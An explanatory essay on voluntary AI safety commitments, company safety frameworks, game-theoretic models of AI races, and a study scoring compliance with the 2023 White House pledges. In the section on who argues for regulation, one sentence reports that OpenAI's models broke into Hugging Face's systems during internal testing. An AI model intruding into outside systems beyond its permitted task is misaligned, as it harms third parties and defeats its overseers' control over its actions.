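# Broken and loosened voluntary AI safety commitments as evidence for binding law

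## The promises and the argument built on them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and report on their models, and when they will hold a model back. No statute requires them, and no regulator can directly enforce them. They became the main instrument of AI safety policy in the United States in July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained a first set from seven companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East also made commitments. Both sets mostly cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

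Companies have kept some of these promises, missed others and rewritten a few. Many legislators, researchers and campaigners read that record as evidence that companies break or loosen promises under competitive pressure. They conclude that only binding law will hold, meaning a statute or regulation that imposes a duty and sets a penalty for breach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the international inspection of nuclear sites. Rost included the AI companies' commitments because, on his account, they are what actually governs the most capable systems, and he rated their institutional design the weakest of the six. He acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's.

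### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven signatories, on 21 July 2023, according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

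In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook:

1. to red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack a model in search of dangerous abilities, among them help with biological weapons, cyberattack and self-replication;
2. to work towards sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and with each other;
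3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish, with each significant new model, a safety report covering its capabilities, its limits and the tests it went through;
7. to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
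8. to build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The list has no deadlines or penalties. In PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

The scope clause narrows the list further. Where the first seven companies' commitments refer to particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then falls within scope. If it means the day of release, a company does not have to produce a safety report for a new model that is less powerful than a rival's best. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the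 September text for the second round, instead uses the signing company's own most advanced model as the comparison. It also adds that the companies would red-team and share information only in ways consistent with their contracts and with privacy law, and would consider the listed dangers "where relevant" to the model.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They did not specify whose regulations, or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the commitments, but as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, nobody undid the commitments themselves. A company could still argue that a later statute in California or the European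 Union has ended its promise.

The White House made the case for legislation before any company had broken its voluntary commitments. In July 2023 it called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it described them as a bridge to government action.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety framework

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed a second set of promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text and the names. Nine of the companies had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies (Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI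 and MiniMax) joined later, and the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with new names on 7 February 2025.

The signatories reaffirmed all eight White House practices almost word for word, so companies such as Mistral and Naver took on the American list too. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. It promised to define in the framework the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

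Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have a say in the thresholds, though a company's home government is included only "as appropriate". Companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

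A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Usually, the company first describes how a model could lead to disaster, such as by helping a novice build a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this would become possible, and tests its models against that threshold before release and often during training. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as tighter security for the weights or filters on what the model will answer, and must wait if they are not ready.

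OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could for instance enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

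Not every framework has all these parts. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that nine of the 12 published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all 12 provided for their own revision. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the Seoul text as more real than almost any other kind of commitment, but complained that hardly anyone read the frameworks closely or checked whether companies followed them.

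### Broken, late, loosened and conditional promises

Critics often file four different events under "broken promises". The difference matters because the four do not support the same conclusion.

A company breaks a commitment when it fails to meet terms that are still in force. To prove a breach, a critic needs the wording in force at the time and evidence of what the company did. Compliance with the Seoul deadline is easy to check. In December 2025, about ten months after the French summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

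Nvidia was on the same list in METR's March 2025 edition but had published a framework by December, so it was in breach for a time and then fulfilled its commitment late. The delay matters more if Nvidia released a dangerous model in the meantime. Lateness is also weak evidence of competitive pressure, since an understaffed policy team would cause the same delay. Sometimes there is too little evidence to tell a late promise from a broken one. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, and by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Unless the parties had set a deadline, that report alone isn't enough to establish whether the three were late or had broken their promise.

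A company loosens a commitment when it rewrites it to require less, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. The company can then comply fully with the weaker rule. Whether the rewrite is itself a breach depends on what the company had said about revisions. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their "approaches" evolve, provided that they told the public and gave reasons. On a narrow reading, they may change their methods but not their promise to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. But the clause refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and that promise is in paragraph IV, so on a wider reading a company could drop the promise and still comply with the Seoul text.

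Some promises were conditional from the start. Examples include the White House scope clause and the competitor clause in some safety frameworks, which lets a company lower its safeguards or accept more risk because of what rivals have done. A company that relies on such a clause has not broken its promise, even if the promise was weak. Since the promise was never firm, the clause cannot be evidence that competition overcame a firm promise, though it may be good evidence that competition shaped the drafting.

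Vague wording makes these distinctions harder to draw. The fourth White House commitment allowed companies to include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, under which they pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, complained in 2024 that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with the models themselves. He also conceded, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that a programme with many such exclusions arguably still complied. A reader can call that a breach or a loophole, because the commitment's wording supports either reading.

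### The argument in five premises

Few advocates set their case out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. AI companies made public promises about safety, in terms definite enough for an outsider to tell whether they kept them.
2. Companies broke or loosened many of those promises.
3. Competition was the cause: each company feared that keeping its word would cost it ground to rivals.
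4. Binding law would remove that cause, because it would put the same duty on every rival at once.
5. Such a law would be worth its costs.

From these the advocates conclude that governments should legislate and stop relying on promises.

The texts give the first premise mixed support. The Seoul publication deadline is definite, but Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the White House list that could be judged met or unmet, and had to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own before they could assess anyone.

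To support the second premise, an advocate needs to count the cases, including the promises that companies kept, and sort each into the right one of the four kinds. Cases are especially hard to sort when a company has published nothing about them. Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53%, using only what companies had published about themselves. The companies had never promised to publish evidence of compliance, except under the commitment on public reporting, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a breach.

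The third premise needs the most evidence, because a company in a race may drop a safeguard for other reasons. It may have found the safeguard too expensive regardless of competition, discovered that nobody knew how to measure the threshold it had set, or lost interest when a new administration stopped asking for the safeguard. Better evidence would be an internal document or public admission that names rivals as the reason, a change that closely follows a rival's release, or a difference in conduct between companies under heavy and light commercial pressure. Cases in which companies held back during the race count against the premise, at least in its strong form.

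The fourth premise is a claim about law, so the record of broken promises cannot establish it. It needs evidence from AI statutes already in force and from other industries. A statute removes the competitive penalty for caution only if it reaches every serious rival, including those abroad, and is enforced. Its effect also depends on what it requires. In the passage that METR quotes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. This makes breaking a commitment in the framework a breach of law, but on that passage alone, a company might still loosen the framework and then comply with the looser version.

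Evaluating the fifth premise requires estimates of how much compliance costs, whether the burden keeps small firms out of the market, and how much harm the rules prevent. The harm prevented is the hardest to estimate because the harms have mostly not happened.

A legal duty with a penalty might still help even if carelessness, rather than competition, explains most of the broken promises, because penalties give companies a reason to pay attention whatever the cause of the neglect. But the argument's first three premises could all be true and its conclusion still false if the law came too late or targeted the wrong risks.

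### Who makes the argument

Think tank researchers made a version of the argument for binding law from the first week. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called the White House promises a valuable first step and added, "that step must lead towards future binding regulations." No company had yet had time to break its promises, so his case did not depend on their having done so.

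A year later, watchdogs could cite the companies' record. Grant Fergusson of the digital-rights group EPIC told Transformer that the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development and use" without much follow-through. Chris Painter of METR said in the same article, "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." Both were talking about compliance and checking, and neither blamed competition in those remarks.

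The claim about competition is more prominent in the reactions to the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said of self-regulation, "That's a recipe for disaster." In *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, the cybersecurity specialist Michael Adjei argued that speed in the race attracts investment while safety is treated as a brake, and that "when commercial pressure meets a voluntary promise, the promise doesn't always win." Because he says only "doesn't always," his claim is much weaker than the third premise and easier to defend.

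In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States objected that the same accord compelled nothing and left the signers' commercial incentives unchanged. The committee negotiates binding security agreements with companies, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. The 2023 commitments, which the official considered more detailed, had no enforcement mechanism either.

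AI companies now argue in similar terms. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wrote that the prospect of AI that speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments." He wanted common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting, applied to the few frontier laboratories and not to start-ups. He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. Two months earlier, OpenAI had revealed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

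Lehane reaches the advocates' conclusion by a different argument. He argues that capabilities have outgrown a system in which the laboratories largely set their own rules. He does not say that OpenAI or anyone else broke a promise, and he does not blame competition. His article is good evidence that a leading company now accepts the case for regulation in principle, but it provides little evidence on the second and third premises. Self-interest could also be a motive, since a company that already pays for extensive testing loses less from a rule that makes its rivals pay too. OpenAI has not given up on voluntary measures. Lehane proposed industry standards "with or without government support", and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment.

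Defenders of voluntary rules say that promises are quicker to make and easier to change than statutes. The White House had its first commitments in July 2023, and more than three years later Lehane was still asking Congress for a law. Wang and colleagues, though critical of the results, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. Several people told Transformer that promises also let policymakers see early versions of a rule in practice before they write it. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, stresses the reach of the Seoul text, which both American and Chinese companies signed. In October 2026 the Cato Institute's Juan Londono, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an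 Innovative Solution*, welcomed the new White House accord as in many ways a positive step, while noting that it left questions of frontier governance open. The argument from speed is strong in a field where a test can be obsolete within a year. But a company that is free to revise a promise when the science changes can also revise it when a rival pulls ahead, and defenders of voluntary rules need to explain how outsiders would know which had happened.

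## Models and experiments on promises under competition

The third premise in the case for binding law is that companies break or loosen their promises because of competition. Economists test whether this makes sense by writing down what each company would gain from every combination of choices, then working out what a self-interested company would do. This method does not assume bad faith, since a company may have meant its promise and may still prefer an industry in which everybody keeps such promises.

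### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each promised to keep a costly safeguard, such as a month of testing before every release. In each round, which might be one generation of models, each company keeps or drops the safeguard without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, market position and its own exposure to an accident. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

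| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Company drops | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the rival keeps its safeguard, the company gets 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. If the rival drops its safeguard, the company gets 4 by dropping its own and 2 by keeping it. The company gets 2 more by dropping in either case, so in a single round both companies drop their safeguards and get 4 each, although both would have preferred the 6 they would get if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

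An expected fine (the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) above 2 reverses the result. At an expected fine of 3, a company that drops its safeguard gets 5 against a rival that keeps and 1 against a rival that drops, so keeping is better either way. Lost customers or resigning researchers would have the same effect as a fine if they lowered the company's payoff by more than 2. But the penalty has to apply to both companies. If a law fines only one of them, that company keeps its safeguard and gets 2, while its rival drops and gets 8. A national law that doesn't cover foreign competitors could produce this outcome.

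When companies interact repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can replace the fine. Suppose each company keeps its safeguard until it catches the other cheating, then permanently drops its own from the next round. The threat is credible because a company's best response to a rival that has dropped its safeguard is to do the same. Let p be the chance per round that a company detects cheating, and let w be the weight it gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. At w = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 today.

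A company that cheats for one round gains 2 at once. With probability p its rival finds out, and the cheat then gets 4 instead of 6 in every later round. That stream of losses is worth 2w/(1 − w) today. The promise therefore holds if

p × 2w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/(1 + p).

Cheating for several rounds in a row leads to the same condition. The table shows the lowest weight on the future at which promises hold without law, and the fine a regulator would need in a single round if it had the same chance of detecting a breach.

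| Chance of detection per round | Lowest weight on the future | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 20 |

Poor detection weakens both remedies. A regulator that catches one breach in four must set the fine above 8 for the expected fine to exceed 2. A statute with modest fines and no inspectors may deter breaches no better than a promise does.

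The weight a company puts on the future also depends on whether it expects the game to continue. If it thinks each round has a one-in-four chance of being the last, because somebody may win the race outright, its weight cannot be above 0.75, however patient it is. That is high enough when rivals detect all cheating but too low when they detect only a quarter of it. A high enough weight makes it possible for companies to keep their promises but does not guarantee that they will. Two companies that each expect the other to drop its safeguards can both do so in the first round and never restore them, because neither would gain by restoring them alone.

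### Races with a shared risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which resembles a single-round game. In the version in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), several teams compete to be the first to build a transformative AI system. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's probability of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety, and it collects the benefits only if it avoids disaster. A team that cuts safety improves its odds of winning, which gives the others a reason to cut safety too.

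Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Remedies that can help in some of the settings they study include mergers, regulation of resources and ways for firms to commit themselves. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, but also that firms may hold back, letting a rival run a risky experiment and learning from it.

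In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once, so no team can observe a rival and respond. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The firms can race, or they can "pace", meaning they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

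The outcome depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from progress. Here g is the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the risk along the racing path as one number, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone, and lasting joint pacing is not.
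- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that start level are each worth about 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% by slowing down alone. It gets 0.3396 if it paces until a rival that never slows has caught up and then resumes racing, against 0.3448 if it races immediately. A firm that cares only about profit would therefore refuse to slow down.

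A promise could matter most in this middle range, where both firms prefer pacing but each needs a reason to expect it of the other. A public commitment might supply that reason. When the hazard is low, neither firm has an incentive to keep a promise to pace, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so a hazard that is low in this sense can still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account. A government might therefore want a binding limit even if no company had promised anything.

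Detection matters as much here as in the two-company game. AI companies often use models internally well before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and revealing it. During the delay, a firm can speed up unseen and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. When the hazard is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress, because quick discovery makes cheating less attractive.

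*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same economists, models whether competing firms will stop racing for good. It opens with remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, firms that observe each other perfectly stop at a point that can be calculated. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster. If it travels faster, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, though each firm would rather stop second. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop.

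### How much one company's restraint achieves

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify what a single cautious company can do, which none of the papers above does. Gan's working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

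Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It keeps that share for the whole period. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. At each moment the hazard, or rate at which catastrophe strikes, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model that capable in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The monthly hazards sum to H, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H).

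A laboratory that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the risks of that level. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it. If safety research produced no knowledge, laboratories would not slow development, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out the stakes of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory keeps the value of its business, and one wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

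| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for the race are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the 50% share, and then adjusted the value of a head start until racing laboratories would choose that share. The 69 months is a result of the model, in a scenario where capability research nearly stops. With that research at 0.06% of computing power, progress continues mainly because the stock of chips doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do.

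Gan then holds one laboratory to the 0.06% share and lets the other two respond. They cut their own research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. If the cautious laboratory cuts only to 10%, its rivals settle at 46% and the probability of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three cut to 10%.

Gan concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which is true in this calibration. But the cautious laboratory is one of three, and 27% is not far below a third. Its rivals also slow down a little, whereas under a strong version of the race argument they would speed up to take its place. Gan notes that with a smaller prize, rivals would respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. A larger difficulty is that the cautious laboratory has no reason to stay cautious. At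 the common rule's pace, each laboratory would gain by breaking away, so a voluntary pledge to that pace would not hold.

This last result depends heavily on the model's design. Each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can watch the others and threaten to speed up if they cheat. That threat sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the promise in the repeated two-company game. Gan lists the fixed shares among the model's limits, says that strategies that change over time could alter the outcome, and leaves detection and response to a separate paper. Among its other limits, the model holds safety effort fixed, leaves customer revenue out of what laboratories maximize, and uses a calibration that illustrates a scenario but does not estimate any real company's risk. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the assumed 50% share is not an equilibrium, however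 valuable a head start is.

The model also separates two reasons for haste that the third premise combines. Laboratories compete for the prize, and each counts only its own share of the hazard it creates, which would make it hurry even if arriving first earned nothing extra. Removing the competition closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the other cause first. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% when he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. Competition for the prize may therefore account for less than half of the excess risk, even in a model built to represent a race.

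In Gan's model, a law slows the laboratories only if it limits what they compete on. Gan finds that the White House accord of September 2026 would leave the race as fast as before because it sets no limit on speed. Writing the same terms into law would still let each company set its own pace. In the model, a rule that raised safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the laboratories would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%.

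Gan finds one alternative to a binding limit, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research, so they would voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace. He concedes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

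### Pledges that rivals can punish

The main theoretical case for voluntary commitments comes from researchers who worry that governments will regulate too much. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues model a race in which each team develops AI either safely or unsafely. Safe development is slower and costs more, but unsafe development risks a disaster that destroys everything the team has earned. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the most successful strategy, to study which strategies spread.

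In their main example, unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, and their formulas give three zones. If the risk of disaster is above about 78%, teams choose safety without any pressure. Below about 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves the teams better off as a group. In between, unsafe development still spreads, but the group would do better with safety. Only the middle zone needs a remedy, and a regulator who punished every unsafe team would leave the teams worse off in the low-risk zone. Early in a technology's development, nobody may know which zone it is in.

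Han and colleagues therefore let two teams choose, before they start, whether to commit to developing safely. The agreement stands only if both accept. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment, but in the main version of the model even a safety-minded rival then develops unsafely too. A team that accepts and then cheats can be slowed down as a penalty, either by its partner, which also slows itself down by doing so, or by an outside institution. Han and colleagues report that such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in all three zones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, repeats the finding and adds that private and common interests conflict less when some competitors have far more connections and influence than others, which reduces the need for regulation.

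This challenges the view that only law can hold companies to their word, but it gives less support to the promises AI companies have actually made. The pledges in the model have a defined partner, lapse if the partner declines, and carry a penalty for cheating. The White House and Seoul commitments have none of these features. Han and colleagues call their pledges "binding agreements" and name the European Union and the United Nations as bodies that might punish violations. If companies can choose whether to join but face outside penalties for violations after joining, the arrangement falls somewhere between the voluntary commitments of 2023 and a statute.

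AI companies also have no clear way to punish one another. A company cannot slow a rival's research the way the partner in the model can. It could stop restraining itself, but the public would then face the risk from two careless companies instead of one. An agreement among competitors on how fast to develop raises questions of competition law, as Gan acknowledges about his common rule.

Customers might punish companies that cut corners on safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a related model in which, each round, the market has some chance of discovering that a team is unsafe, and buyers then refuse its product. That would act like the fine in the two-company game, provided that buyers can tell which company cut corners and care enough to stop buying from it.

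The low-risk zone depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues compare the teams' own payoffs, and a team that takes risks loses its earnings if a disaster occurs. If the disaster also harmed people outside the race, unsafe development would benefit society over a narrower range of risks, and punishing it would less often be over-regulation.

### Promises and races in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested that view in experiments, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. They studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where each user gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does. They compared groups that could talk and make agreements, groups that could only punish one another, and groups that could do both. They concluded that self-governance is possible.

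Field evidence had prompted the work. The conference version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* cites fishers, irrigators and herders who had repeatedly made credible commitments without an outside authority. These people also watched each other and punished those who broke the rules. Their example suggests that people can enforce promises without the state, but it does not show that promises need no enforcement. Fishers who share a harbour can also see much of what their neighbours do, while an AI company cannot see a rival's unreleased models.

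A recent experiment has a setting much closer to AI, though it did not test promises. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. The analysis included 338 people. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more at once. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. A player who won or tied risked a setback that could wipe out all their earnings from the task. The chance of the setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

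The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice. The setback resembles a fine that takes everything a winner has earned, so the first result gives reason not to predict the effect of penalties from payoffs alone. The experiment is an imperfect test of deterrence, though, because a player who expected to lose the race had no reason to fear the setback.

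An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance gave more support to the idea of a race. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the estimate implies that the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it than if the opponent had played safe.

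The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the estimate was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the coefficients are small and in the opposite direction.

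Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The researchers say later experiments should test remedies such as commitment, monitoring and liability. This experiment offers suggestive evidence that people copy a competitor's risk-taking, but no evidence on whether a promise would have stopped them.

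### From a model to a particular company

The models show that the third premise is coherent. A company can mean its promise, prefer that every company keep its own, and still do better by breaking it when a rival might break first. In the models, companies can also keep their promises without any law if they can see what their rivals are doing, expect to compete for a long time, and fear the disaster enough. The outcome depends on quantities such as the chance of detection and the value of a lead. Their values in these models are assumptions, not measurements from an AI company.

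No model can establish that competition influenced a company's decision in a given case. A company that drops a safeguard after a rival's release behaves as the two-company game predicts, but outsiders would see the same behavior if the safeguard had proved unworkable that month.

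## How companies scored on the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues compiled what they call the first comprehensive record of how companies acted on the White House commitments. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the eight commitments and scored all 16 signatories on each. The average score was a little over half the maximum, which advocates of binding law can cite as evidence for their second premise, that companies broke or loosened many of their promises.

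### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues split each commitment into two to seven indicators, each quoting the commitment's words. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what those words describe, and 0 otherwise. The researchers gathered blog posts, technical reports, safety reports and policies, then ran an automated web search for each pair of company and indicator to catch any documents they had missed. Their cutoff was 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores through what they published. For indicators about a particular model, they examined the company's flagship at the cutoff date, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

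Two of the four researchers independently scored every pair. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who each gave a 1 to a random 53% of the pairs would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The average would have been 24 percentage points lower if every disputed score had become a 0 than if every one had become a 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. They wrote their detailed criteria as disagreements came up, so the rubric was not fixed before scoring began.

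### One indicator from wording to score

The third White House commitment covers the security of model weights. Part of it requires "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To meet Wang and colleagues' criterion for this part, a company must restrict access to authorized staff who need it for their role, and the restriction must apply specifically to weights, not only to data or code.

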